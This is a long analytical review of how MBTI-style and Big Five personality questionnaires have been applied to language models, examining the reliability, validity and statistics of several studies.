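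Zhang and colleagues then compared eleven base models with their aligned versions, which developers had trained further to be helpful and safe. Most models, base and aligned, leaned towards extraversion, intuition, feeling and judging. The aligned version scored higher on extraversion in eight of the eleven pairs, on sensing in nine and on judging in eight. If alignment had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 7% of the time on any one scale, and about 24% of the time on at least one of four independent scales. The three shifts together are more suggestive, but some of the models are closely related, such as Llama-2 and Llama-3, so the eleven pairs are not independent evidence.

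Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that a model's MBTI type is closely related to its safety. They tested Cui and colleagues' sixteen English and sixteen Chinese models for toxic text, judgment about privacy, and stereotyping. Introverted models, for example, did better on privacy but worse on toxicity and stereotyping. The models did about equally well on general knowledge and reasoning, so the differences in safety were not just differences in ability.

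All 32 models were derived from Llama-2-7B or Baichuan-7B-chat, so there are only two families to compare. Four scales and three kinds of safety gave twelve possible links. Eight had the same direction in both families, three differed, and one, between judging–perceiving and toxicity, was negligible in both. In the three that differed, feeling went with better privacy and fairness in the English models but worse in the Chinese ones, and perceiving went with better privacy only in the Chinese ones. If the directions were random, they would match on at least eight of the eleven non-negligible links about 11% of the time, so the matches are not strong evidence.

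It is also doubtful that the models had the types they were named after. Zhang and colleagues give full MBTI scores for three of them, and none matches its name under their own rule that a score above 50% decides the letter:

| Intended type | Extraversion | Sensing | Thinking | Judging | Type by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFJ | 63% | 55% | 24% | 75% | ESFJ |
| ESFJ | 79% | 44% | 24% | 71% | ENFJ |
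| ISTP | 50.3% | 47% | 53% | 42% | ENTP |

Five of the twelve letters are wrong. Either the training did not produce the intended types or the questionnaire could not detect them.

Zhang and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing the models' personalities directly. They averaged a model's internal activity over sentences that expressed one letter, then subtracted the average for the opposite letter to get a steering vector. They added a multiple of this vector to one of the model's layers as it wrote. Steering an ISTJ model towards ISTP improved its privacy score by about 43% and its fairness score by about 10%, relative to the original scores.

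This is better evidence than a correlation, but the team tried it on only three models, after searching for the layer and strength that worked best. They changed J to P in one model, F to T in another and N to S in the third, yet all three got better at privacy and fairness and worse on toxicity. If each letter had its own effect on safety, three different changes would be unlikely to have the same result. The team's earlier comparison also found that J–P made no real difference to toxicity. Perhaps adding any large vector to these layers disturbs the models in much the same way. Steering with vectors unrelated to personality would help test this.

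The team also tried the reverse, steering three models towards safer behaviour and then repeating the MBTI. Every score moved by less than four percentage points, and no model's four-letter type changed.

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by analogy with people. For example, they say that observant "sensing" types are quicker to notice hazards. Much of the research they cite is about safety at work, which has little to do with whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes. They also found that models with more extraversion, intuition or feeling were somewhat easier to misuse, but they tested this only on the English family. They acknowledge that the human research shows correlation, not causation, and that the link in models needs more study.

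### Tests that only look like the MBTI

The official MBTI is proprietary, so researchers often use substitutes. Clearer Thinking, which published Ferretti and colleagues' comparison of personality tests, wrote its own "Jungian Type" test for that reason. Pan and Zeng used a test with as many items as the official Form M, but took their scoring rules from a third-party website.

The most common substitute is 16Personalities, whose 60 statements La Cava and Tagarelli used. According to its *Our Framework* page, the site borrowed the MBTI's letters because they are simple and convenient, but dropped Jung's functions as too hard to measure and "reworked" the Big Five traits instead. Many of its statements would fit into a Big Five questionnaire. For example, "You struggle with deadlines" counts towards judging–perceiving but sounds like low conscientiousness, and "You enjoy watching people argue"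 counts towards thinking–feeling but sounds like low agreeableness.

The site also has a fifth scale, which closely resembles neuroticism, the trait that the MBTI leaves out. People who resist stress and seldom worry get an A, for assertive, and people who are self-conscious and sensitive to stress get a T, for turbulent.

16Personalities reports alphas of 0.75 to 0.87 from 10,000 people, and retest correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 from 2,900 people who took the test again after five to seven months. These figures are respectable, but they come from the site itself and apply only to humans. They also are not evidence of the MBTI's reliability, because the two are, according to the site, "not the same test, the same theory, or the same organization". 16Personalities publishes guidance asking AI systems to distinguish between them.

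Researchers who test models have been less careful. *When Personality Meets Quantization* describes the 60 statements as "the standardized MBTI questionnaire". Eleven of them, including "You often feel overwhelmed" and "You rarely feel insecure", belong to the A–T scale. The scoring rules cover only the four MBTI pairs, so the models' answers to these eleven items are not scored. A study of 16Personalities types in models is therefore closer to a study of four Big Five traits, with the scores converted to letters and the items on the fifth trait discarded.

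Another free substitute is the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales (OEJTS), which Eric Jorgenson developed in 2014. According to Morningstar Developments' *Open Extended Jungian Type Scales*, a copy of the test's introduction, respondents place themselves on a five-point scale between two opposite descriptions, and the test is only for education or entertainment. Its graded answers keep more information than a choice between two options, but like 16Personalities, it is not the official MBTI.

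### ENFJ or ISTJ?

*When Personality Meets Quantization* tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each at full precision and in three compressed versions. Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. Compression therefore had little effect on the type, although the published types don't show how close any model came to changing a letter.

The paper suggests that ENFJ reflects the warm, helpful persona that developers train into assistants. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation if Zhang and colleagues are right that most base models lean the same way before that training. The tendency may come partly from the text models learn from, or from how they respond to questionnaires in general.

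Telling a model to be another type worked only some of the time. The full-precision version of Llama-3.1-8B matched the requested type for 7 of the 16 types, and the most compressed version for 5. INTJ was the only introverted type among the 7. At full precision, the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, came out as ENFJ whatever type they were told to be. The paper calls this robustness. The result is surprising because these models can usually play a part, and the test may have failed to detect the role.

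In another experiment, the researchers mixed the probabilities from an earlier layer of the model into its final answer:

score = log p(final layer) + λ × log p(earlier layer).

As λ increased from 5 to 40, Llama-3.1-8B moved from ENFJ through several other types, unless the prompt had told it to be an ENFJ. But even at λ = 5, the earlier layer has five times the weight of the final one. This shows that heavy interference with the model can change its type, but not that the type would change in ordinary use.

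A test based on models' replies to ordinary requests gave a very different picture. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, gave 18 models one prompt for each letter pair:

- For E–I, they asked what a transformer is, meaning the design behind most language models.
- For S–N, they asked for a summary of the key events of the Apollo 11 mission.
- For T–F, they asked whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save five pedestrians.
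- For J–P, they asked for a three-day travel plan.

Claude Opus 4.1 then judged each reply against a written guide. Eleven models came out as ISTJ and five as ESTJ. Llama-3.1-405B came out as ISFJ and GPT-OSS-20B as ESTP. Pei and colleagues suggest that developers reward models for clear, logical and decisive answers, and that this produces the S, T and J.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts called for sensing and judging replies. The guide counts a chronological list of facts as sensing, and such a list is the natural way to summarise the key events of a mission. It counts a day-by-day schedule as judging, which is what most people mean by a travel plan. With only one prompt for each pair, there is no way to separate the model's style from the demands of the task. Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the 18 models, so it assessed its own replies. Another of the 18, Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed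 the experiments and analysed the data under human guidance, because the paper was for a conference that required each paper's main author to be an AI.

Qwen2.5-14B, the one model in both studies, was an ENTJ on the questionnaire at full precision and an ISTJ according to the judge. The letters stand for different things in the two tests, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model describes itself inaccurately. On the questionnaire, an E means agreeing with statements such as "You enjoy participating in group activities," while in Pei and colleagues' guide it means explaining a technical term at length, with analogies and plenty of context.

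## Can a Big Five test of a language model be reliable and valid?

A Big Five test can be reliable and valid for some language models, in a limited sense. When a large instruction-tuned model plays a series of described people, its scores are consistent, agree across two questionnaires and fit what it writes in character. The best evidence for this comes from Serapio-García and colleagues' study of 18 models, the most thorough attempt to validate such a test. The study is much weaker evidence about the character of a model that has not been given a persona.

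In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues adapted Big Five items for models to create the Machine Personality Inventory. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) later extended it in *SAC* because they found five broad traits too coarse. Serapio-García and colleagues objected that researchers before them had collected scores without formally checking them against the standards psychologists apply to tests of people.

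### The design

The 18 models, six base and twelve instruction-tuned, came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Several families included both kinds at the same size, or the same kind at several sizes, so the team could study the effects of instruction tuning and size separately.

Besides the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items per trait, each model rated 75 items from four questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity. (The paper speaks of 11 further tests, but these are 11 subscales of the four questionnaires.)

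The 1,250 prompts for each item combine the 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Across all items, this makes 523,750 answers per model. The introductions barely differ, with "Thinking about the statement" in one and "Reflecting on the statement" in another, so most of the meaningful variation comes from the biographies.

The biographies are meant to turn one model into many respondents, which random sampling doesn't necessarily do. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) also tried a Big Five questionnaire without personas, and the answers varied too little for factor analysis even at higher temperatures.

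Many of the biographies mention only jobs, pets and hobbies, but some include statements that nearly answer items on the questionnaire. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. Another is "a happy person", and a third has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A model that rates extraversion or neuroticism items to match these descriptions shows that it understands them.

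### Are the scores consistent?

The study used three indices of reliability. Cronbach's alpha, defined earlier, is high when the items of a scale rise and fall together. Guttman's lambda-6 depends on how well the items predict one another:

lambda-6 = 1 − (sum of the items' unexplained variances / variance of the total score).

An item's unexplained variance is the variance left after a regression predicts the item from all the others on the scale. McDonald's omega estimates how much of the total score's variance comes from a single factor that the items share. Serapio-García and colleagues required all three coefficients to reach 0.70.

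The requirement was useful for PaLM 62B, a base model. On conscientiousness, its lambda-6 was 0.93 and its omega rounded to 1.00, but its alpha was −0.55. Alpha turns negative when items that should rise together move in opposite directions. This can happen if a prompt raises a model's answers to both "works hard" and "is lazy", because scoring reverses the answer to "is lazy". Lambda-6 can stay high because each item still predicts the other. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the model gave extreme answers to some items or misinterpreted them.

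High alphas also call for some caution, because alpha rises with the number of items. On a 60-item scale, an alpha of 0.75 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.05, and an alpha of 0.95 requires about 0.24. Flan-PaLM 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, scored 0.75 for openness, which counts as acceptable even though its answers to different openness items were, on average, barely correlated. GPT-4o's alphas of 0.95 to 0.97 are stronger evidence of consistent answers.

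### Do two questionnaires agree?

To show convergent validity, a model's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average.

For discriminant validity, that figure had to exceed the average size of the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40. The table gives the results for five models, from weakest to strongest. The reliability columns show the range across the five IPIP-NEO traits.

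| Model | Alpha | Lambda-6 | Omega | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | .03 to .05 | .08 to .09 | .21 to .26 | −.01 | .02 | −.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .29 to .53 | .33 to .55 | .37 to .53 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .75 to .93 | .92 to .97 | .94 to .97 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .94 to .97 | .89 to .96 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
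| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .97 to .99 | .96 to .98 | .90 | .42 | .48 |

All six base models failed, and size alone did not help. Llama 2 70B had an average same-trait correlation of 0.00, no better than the 7B version. Among the twelve instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better, and ten reached a same-trait correlation of 0.60. Llama 2-Chat 7B fell just short at 0.59.

Fewer models gave scores that distinguished one trait from another. GPT-3.5 Turbo had excellent reliability, but its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55. Five models reach the 0.40 gap in the paper's summary table, but seven reach it in the more detailed one. The difference comes from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which has a gap of 0.39 in the summary table and 0.42 in the detailed one, and GPT-4o mini, which has 0.38 and 0.43.

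Differences that small mean little, because the 1,250 sets of answers are not independent. Each biography appears 25 times with slightly different instructions, and two of the 50 biographies describe the same widowed photographer in almost the same words. If the wording of the instructions has little effect, the real sample size is closer to 50. A correlation of 0.80 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.88, instead of 0.78 to 0.82. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama 2 would still be clear.

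Even GPT-4o's traits overlap a good deal. The average correlation between its different traits was 0.42, while the paper describes the Big Five as only weakly correlated in people. Perhaps a cheerful biography leads the model to raise all the desirable traits together. *The Personality Trap* (2026) used other personas and a second inventory, the EPQR-A, and found a similar mixture of agreement and overlap. Extraversion and neuroticism scores correlated highly between the BFI and the EPQR-A, but openness on the BFI also correlated moderately with extraversion on the EPQR-A.

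### Do the scores fit other questionnaires?

The team tested criterion validity by checking whether each trait correlated with the same things as it does in people. Extraverted people report more positive emotion, agreeable people are less aggressive, and open people are more creative. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model tested, conscientiousness correlated with achievement at 0.74, conformity at 0.73 and security at 0.59.

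Instruction-tuned models generally did much better than base models. Size had a less consistent effect. For example, conscientiousness scores correlated more strongly with achievement for Llama 2-Chat 7B than for the larger Llama 2-Chat models.

A correlation passed if it had the right direction and was at least as strong as the one in people. This rule is generous because a correlation passes even when the model exaggerates the link between a trait and an outcome, as a stereotype would. For example, a correlation of 0.80 in a model passes when the correlation in people is 0.40.

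The outside criteria were also ratings by the same model under the same biography. A model told that it is shy and unhappy can rate itself low on extraversion and low on positive emotion because the two are associated in ordinary language. Serapio-García and colleagues partly accept this, hypothesizing that the abilities behind language understanding and instruction following also help models link traits to "semantically-related" emotions and behaviour. They also recognize that agreement between questionnaires could be an artifact of the format, so they added a writing task.

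### Turning the traits up and down

Before the writing task, the team tested whether prompts could set a trait to a chosen level. They started with adjectives that Goldberg had linked to the Big Five and expanded the list to 104, in 52 opposite pairs such as silent–talkative and lazy–hardworking. Using the adjectives alone or with "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gave nine levels, with "neither silent nor talkative" in the middle. A prompt for slightly low extraversion starts with one of the 50 biographies, then describes the person as "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on.

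Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies made 2,250 prompts, which the team gave to the twelve instruction-tuned models. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently scores rose with the prompted level. To measure how far scores moved, they took the distance between the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average rank correlation was at least 0.80 for eleven of the twelve models, but how far their scores moved varied greatly. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points on average and GPT-4o's by about 3.5. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores rose in nearly the right order but moved by only 0.78 points. Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 2.97 on neuroticism when asked for an extremely low level and only 3.50 when asked for an extremely high one.

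Setting all five traits at once was harder. The team paired each biography with all 32 combinations of "extremely low" and "extremely high". Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by about 2.5 points per trait, but those for Llama 2-Chat 70B moved by only 1.33, down from about 3.1 when the team set one trait at a time.

These results show fine control over questionnaire answers, which is useful for anyone writing characters. They are weaker as evidence of validity, because the adjectives repeat or paraphrase the questionnaire. A model prompted with "I'm extremely talkative" can score as talkative without having a stable trait.

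### From answers to social media posts

The writing task used one large model from each family: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Each model received the same 2,250 descriptions and wrote Facebook status updates on work, family, free time and other topics. The target was 225,000 updates for Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million for each of the others. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates, then estimated the Big Five traits from the text.

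Questionnaire scores and text-based scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people. The text samples leave little doubt that the traits carried over to some extent. At extremely high neuroticism, one of Flan-PaLM's characters worries about drowning in the bath. At extremely low conscientiousness, another wakes from a four-hour nap and starts a video game.

This is the strongest part of the study, because the program judged free text without access to the questionnaire. But both scores came from the same description in the prompt. The trait level set in the prompt had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the questionnaire score and 0.77 with the text-based score. If the description were the only link between the answers and the posts, the two would correlate at about 0.95 × 0.77, or 0.73, which is higher than the observed 0.67. This comparison is rough, since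 the 0.67 also covers prompts that set other traits. The questionnaire may therefore add no information about the posts beyond what the prompt gives.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Unlike the human writers, the models were told to be extremely anxious or extremely lazy, for example, and including so many extreme cases raises a correlation. The models were also told to make every update "reflect the person's character and description". Some of the content came straight from the prompt. The prompt for extremely low openness included the words "extremely socially conservative", although Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the conservative politics in low-openness posts may reflect bias in the training data.

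### Simulated people and default characters

For Sühr and colleagues, the underlying problem is whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. Serapio-García and colleagues treat it as a population. They hold the model fixed and vary the person it plays, so a high correlation means that the model plays different people consistently and that the questionnaire can tell them apart. This design is right for someone who wants simulated survey respondents, or a chatbot that can play an anxious patient for trainee therapists.

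Someone choosing between two chatbots wants to know whether the one with the higher agreeableness score is actually more agreeable. To find out, a researcher has to give many models the same prompt and treat each model as one respondent. The persona results can't answer this question, because a test may correctly rank the personas that one model plays and still rank the models themselves wrongly.

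In the Flan-PaLM results, for example, the median BFI score for agreeableness rose with model size, from 3.33 at 8B to 3.67 at 62B and 3.89 at 540B. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably with size. The two questionnaires thus gave different results on whether larger models are more agreeable, even though their scores correlated closely within each of the two larger models, with same-trait averages of 0.87 and 0.90. Three related models are too few to settle the question, but a persona study would miss this disagreement.

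*Stable Personas* (2026) shows that an assigned role can dominate the scores. In its experiment on simulated people, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the choice of model for 0.3%. The personas differed in intensity by design, so their share was bound to be large. The choice of model still affected the scores, with personas of moderate intensity averaging 15.7 when Claude played them and 22.1 when GPT-OSS did.

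Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used the other design. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times without a persona, and Contreras averaged the answers so that each model counted once. The items described chatbot habits, such as refusing too much, instead of the Big Five. Alpha was at least 0.93 on all five scales, but the models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' behavior. This doesn't refute the Big Five results, because the questionnaire was different, but it shows that a test can be highly reliable across models and have very little validity.

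Other studies of many models have had mixed results. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests give each model a stable, distinct profile, but calls the validity of human questionnaires for this purpose provisional. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute the profiles of 56 models mainly to response bias. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, examine whether the five factors themselves apply to models.

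### What the researchers say in reply

Serapio-García and colleagues argue that the personas were statistically necessary, because neither a single score nor repeated random samples from one model would have given them matched pairs of scores to correlate. Varying the wording also let them check that the scores did not depend on one phrasing.

Treating each of the 18 models as a single respondent would leave too few respondents for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.78. Narrowing that interval would take many more models, and models from one family are hardly independent of one another.

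The researchers also concede that the personas are unsuitable for ordinary factor analysis, because they repeat the same biographies and do not vary randomly as people do, but they ran an exploratory version anyway. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items grouped with the expected trait, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They argue that the trait scores are still usable because, on average, scores built from the factors correlated strongly with the ordinary scores. For extraversion, however, the correlation was only 0.41 in GPT-4o and 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B.

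They also list as limits that all the tests were in English, that the models chose among fixed options instead of writing replies, and that the posts came from single requests, not conversations. Two of the original researchers and new co-authors later published a follow-up on capability and safety tests, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025). They still wrote that "little is known" about how changing these traits affects behaviour.

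Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) announced that chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested and precisely shaped", but the abstract of *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* claims reliability and validity only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Serapio-García was also more cautious when he spoke to St John's College, Cambridge. He said a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in a real task with the same prompts, and he warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments" made for people.

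## What is gained and lost by choosing the Big Five over the MBTI for a model?

Choosing the Big Five provides graded scores, narrower facets and a scale for neuroticism, but loses a short label that many people recognise and that is simple to mark as right or wrong. The Big Five is the better choice for most evaluations, mainly because it keeps the numerical scores. The studies that gave both kinds of test to the same models can't show whether the five traits suit machines better than the four MBTI scales.

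### One type, different scores

La Cava and Tagarelli gave both tests to twelve models with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters. At a temperature near zero, every model's MBTI type ended in J, and most were ENFJ. Mixtral was INFJ, Mistral was ESFJ and Vicuna was ENTJ, while Falcon's runs split between two types. At a temperature of 0.7, Falcon's runs covered twelve of the sixteen types, but the Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 stayed ENFJ.

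The Big Five Inventory found differences among models that shared a type. The table shows openness, the trait that goes with the letter N in people, for four of the ENFJ models. (La Cava and Tagarelli state the first score; the others follow from their percentage changes.)

| Model | Type | Openness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ENFJ | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | ENFJ | 4.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ENFJ | 4.2 |
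| Llama-3-8B | ENFJ | 3.5 |

The first and last rows differ by 1.2 points on a scale that spans only four points, but all four models get an N.

MBTI letters can also exaggerate differences between models, as they can between people. On a ten-item extraversion scale from 1 to 5, averages of 2.95 and 3.05 get opposite letters even though they differ by only one point on one item, while 3.05 and 4.9 get the same letter.

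The MBTI does not measure neuroticism, a Big Five trait on which nearly all twelve models scored low. The exception was Dolphin, a model without the usual safety training, which scored 3. La Cava and Tagarelli report the effect of temperature in percentages, which makes neuroticism look like the most affected trait because its scores start so low. But in Llama-3-8B, neuroticism rose and conscientiousness fell by about the same amount, 0.4 points.

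### How to read the steering scores

The same problem affects the experiment in which La Cava and Tagarelli told each model what personality to have. They requested each of the sixteen types and a high level of each of the five traits, and ran each request 30 times at each temperature.

For the MBTI they report accuracy, the share of runs in which the model came out as the requested type. Mistral, Mixtral, Vicuna and Llama-2-7B all scored 0.062 at the low temperature, which looks like a slight ability to follow instructions but is what a model earns by ignoring them. If a model returns each type with a fixed probability whatever the request, its average accuracy is

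(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16 = 1/16 = 0.0625.

Mistral always came out as ESFJ, so it was right once in sixteen requests. Mixtral alternated between INFJ and ENFJ and had the same score.

Accuracy also counts a result as wrong when only three of its four letters match the request. Llama-2-7B tested as ENFJ in every run for nine of the sixteen requested types. For the other seven, at least some runs gave another type, but it was the wrong one, so the model still scored 0.062. SOLAR, at the high end, scored 0.785 and matched the request in every run for twelve types.

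A model can even match the requested MBTI type simply because that type is its default. When the prompt added a suitable profession, such as teacher, nine of the twelve models matched ENFJ almost perfectly, but ENFJ was already the most common type without any instructions.

For the Big Five, La Cava and Tagarelli report the percentage change in the requested trait. In every row below, the model finished with the maximum score.

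| Model and requested trait | Reported change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, neuroticism | +233.3% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, openness | +42.6% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| NeuralChat, agreeableness | +25.0% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3, agreeableness | +7.1% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | 0.0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The 233% reflects a real and large change of 3.5 points, but it makes that change look more than five times as large as the 43% change in openness, which was 1.5 points. A change of 0% is ambiguous, because Llama-3-8B had no room to become more conscientious, whereas Mistral, whose openness also changed by 0%, started at 4.5 and could have gone higher. Dividing the change by the room available, (after − before) / (5 − before), would make the first four rows equal and leave the last undefined.

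Most models responded to the Big Five requests, and most failed to match most of the MBTI types. The tasks were unequal, however, so these results don't show that the Big Five is easier for a model to follow. Each Big Five request asked for more of one trait, and most models already leaned that way on every trait but neuroticism. Each MBTI request set four letters at once, and half the types required introversion. Serapio-García and colleagues also got smaller changes when they set all five traits together.

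Vicuna's results show how much the choice of test can matter. At the low temperature, it scored as ENFJ whichever type it was told to be, yet its openness score rose by 50% and its neuroticism score by 67% when it was asked to raise them. Either Vicuna could follow only the simpler Big Five instructions, or its answers to the MBTI items shifted without crossing the cutoffs between types. Graded scores for the MBTI items would have distinguished between these explanations.

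### Two tests, two types

Other researchers have paired a Big Five test with the OEJTS, the free substitute for the MBTI. Heston and Gillette gave both kinds of test to four models in 2025. AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) tested more models with the OEJTS and the 120-item IPIP-NEO, giving each item five times in a fresh context.

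Of 15 OEJTS results from models without a persona, 10 were INTJ. In five runs the Lab also converted the Big Five scores into a type and got ENFJ each time.

The Big Five averages help explain the second result. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, they were about 4.5 for conscientiousness, 4.3 for agreeableness, 3.6 for openness, 3.4 for extraversion and 1.9 for neuroticism. The first four are all above the midpoint of 3, which corresponds to J, F, N and E on the MBTI.

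The two routes therefore agree on N and J and disagree on the other letters. The disagreement over thinking and feeling is not very surprising, since that scale overlaps only modestly with agreeableness even in people, and a chatbot can describe itself as both logical and kind. The disagreement over extraversion is harder to explain, because the two tests' extraversion scales are nearly the same in people, but the models' average was close enough to the middle that a change in wording could change the letter.

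The Lab's report is small and descriptive. It has no named author, some models had six runs and others one, and the five converted types come from a different selection of runs than the 15 direct ones. Still, the result is a reason to name the questionnaire when quoting a model's type. *FATE-5* reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research and recommends using several instruments and question formats.

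Most of Zhang and colleagues' models leaned towards ENFJ even on the official Form M, so their results don't fit a pattern in which models are ENFJ on tests built from Big Five traits, such as 16Personalities, and INTJ on tests closer to Jung. Their models were also older than the Lab's, so the difference in type may partly reflect changes in the models.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* comes closest to a matched comparison. In April 2026 it gave nine models a 50-item Big Five test, the 32-item OEJTS and other questionnaires, in English and Chinese. The Big Five test and the OEJTS had the same instructions, number of runs and rules for repeating a failed question. Both also produced graded scores from 1 to 5, so any difference between them can't come from turning scores into letters.

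The two frameworks were about equally hard for the models to answer. After up to five attempts per item, 17.8% of the Big Five items and 17.2% of the OEJTS items had no usable answer. The share was higher for extraversion, at 25% on the Big Five test and 36% on the OEJTS. Because the OEJTS has only eight items per scale, its extraversion score was based on about five answers on average, so a single answer could change a letter.

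The Big Five did better at telling the models apart. The researchers measured this with partial eta-squared:

partial eta-squared = variation between models / (variation between models + residual variation).

The residual is mostly variation between repeated runs of the same model. The Big Five scales for openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness all ranked above every OEJTS scale. The highest-ranked OEJTS scale, extraversion, came just above the Big Five scale for emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism. Part of the Big Five test's advantage may come from its two extra items per scale, because longer scales average out more noise.

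### The case for the Big Five

The fullest argument for the Big Five comes from research on inferring people's personality from their writing. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) reviews 60 papers, of which 45 used the Big Five and 14 the MBTI. It recommends the Big Five because the model has continuous scores, facets and stronger evidence, and is derived from ordinary language.

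The best-supported reason to choose the Big Five is that its scores are continuous. For example, the four ENFJ models have different openness scores. Continuous scores also let a developer ask for a level between the extremes, which is the aim of *FATE-5*. But they help distinguish models only when the models don't score near the same end of the scale. In the AI Psychometrics Lab data, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 scored about 119.7 and 119.2 out of 120 for conscientiousness, so the Big Five separates them hardly better than the MBTI's letter J does.

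Facets could be useful for models because a broad trait can hide differences that matter to users. Fang and colleagues list compliance and straightforwardness among the facets of agreeableness. A chatbot that gave in to every user and hid its disagreement might score high on compliance and low on straightforwardness, and its average would look unremarkable. But facet scores are less precise. The 120-item IPIP-NEO has only four items per facet, so one odd answer can change a facet score a lot.

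The Big Five also measures neuroticism, which the MBTI does not, but this adds less information than one might expect because models usually score low. AI Psychometrics Lab found that Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 24.7, where the minimum is 24. Exceptions therefore stand out, such as Mistral's small creative model, which had the highest neuroticism in the set. However, in the nine-model study, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) had the most missing answers of any Big Five scale, at 27%, as models often gave no usable answer to questions about moods and worries.

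Fang and colleagues suggest that if people coined words for the traits that matter most, writing should contain more clues to the Big Five than to the MBTI. They cite a study that found weak or mixed signals of MBTI type in tweets and short essays. Their argument concerns how human personality appears in human writing. Even if they are right, a language model trained on that writing may learn how people describe the five traits without differing from other models on those traits.

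The last reason given for choosing the Big Five is its range of validated questionnaires, which have from 15 to 240 items and cover many languages and populations. Several are free to use, unlike the official MBTI. They were validated only on people, though, so the validation is a reason to start with these questionnaires when testing a model but not to trust the model's scores.

### The case for the MBTI

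Researchers who choose the MBTI for models mostly argue that it is more convenient. Song, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation*, considered the Big Five's five scores "difficult to analyze and compare" and preferred the MBTI's sixteen categories. They trained a model to infer a person's type from 50 posts, then applied it to posts and comments written by ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models.

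Each model received a hundred MBTI classifications for its posts and a hundred for its comments, so its result was a distribution over as many as sixteen types, with the rare ones merged into "Others". Two sets of average Big Five scores would have been easier to compare and would have shown the size of the difference on each trait.

Song and colleagues also show how errors in single letters compound in the whole type. An earlier classifier they tested got 73.1% of letters right but only 29.4% of whole types, close to the 28.6% (0.731⁴) expected if errors on the four letters are independent. Their own classifier got 93.3% of letters and 81.0% of whole types right. The problem therefore shrinks when each letter is very accurate, but anyone who reports only the type needs that accuracy on every scale.

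*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* preferred the MBTI as "easier to use and to evaluate", and its experiment was a good test of that reason. The researchers told small models to hold conversations as particular types, and three other language models judged which type each speaker showed. Checking a judgment against the requested letter is easy, but it was hard to get the judges to agree on the letter.

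The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It never reached 0.8, the usual standard for firm conclusions. For sensing–intuition it ranged from 0.024 to 0.164, little better than chance. In one dialogue, a speaker says that six months ago, wearing masks all the time would have seemed unbelievable. Two judges focused on the imagined past and chose intuition, while the third focused on the masks and chose sensing. The study did not test the Big Five, and judges might disagree about openness too. But the judges had to choose one letter or the other, and a rating scale would have let them record a weak or mixed impression.

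*When Personality Meets Quantization* treats the MBTI as a sixteen-class classification problem but acknowledges that the items have no verifiable correct answers. Accuracy can therefore show whether a model follows a request for a type, but not whether an ENFJ result is right for a model that received no such request.

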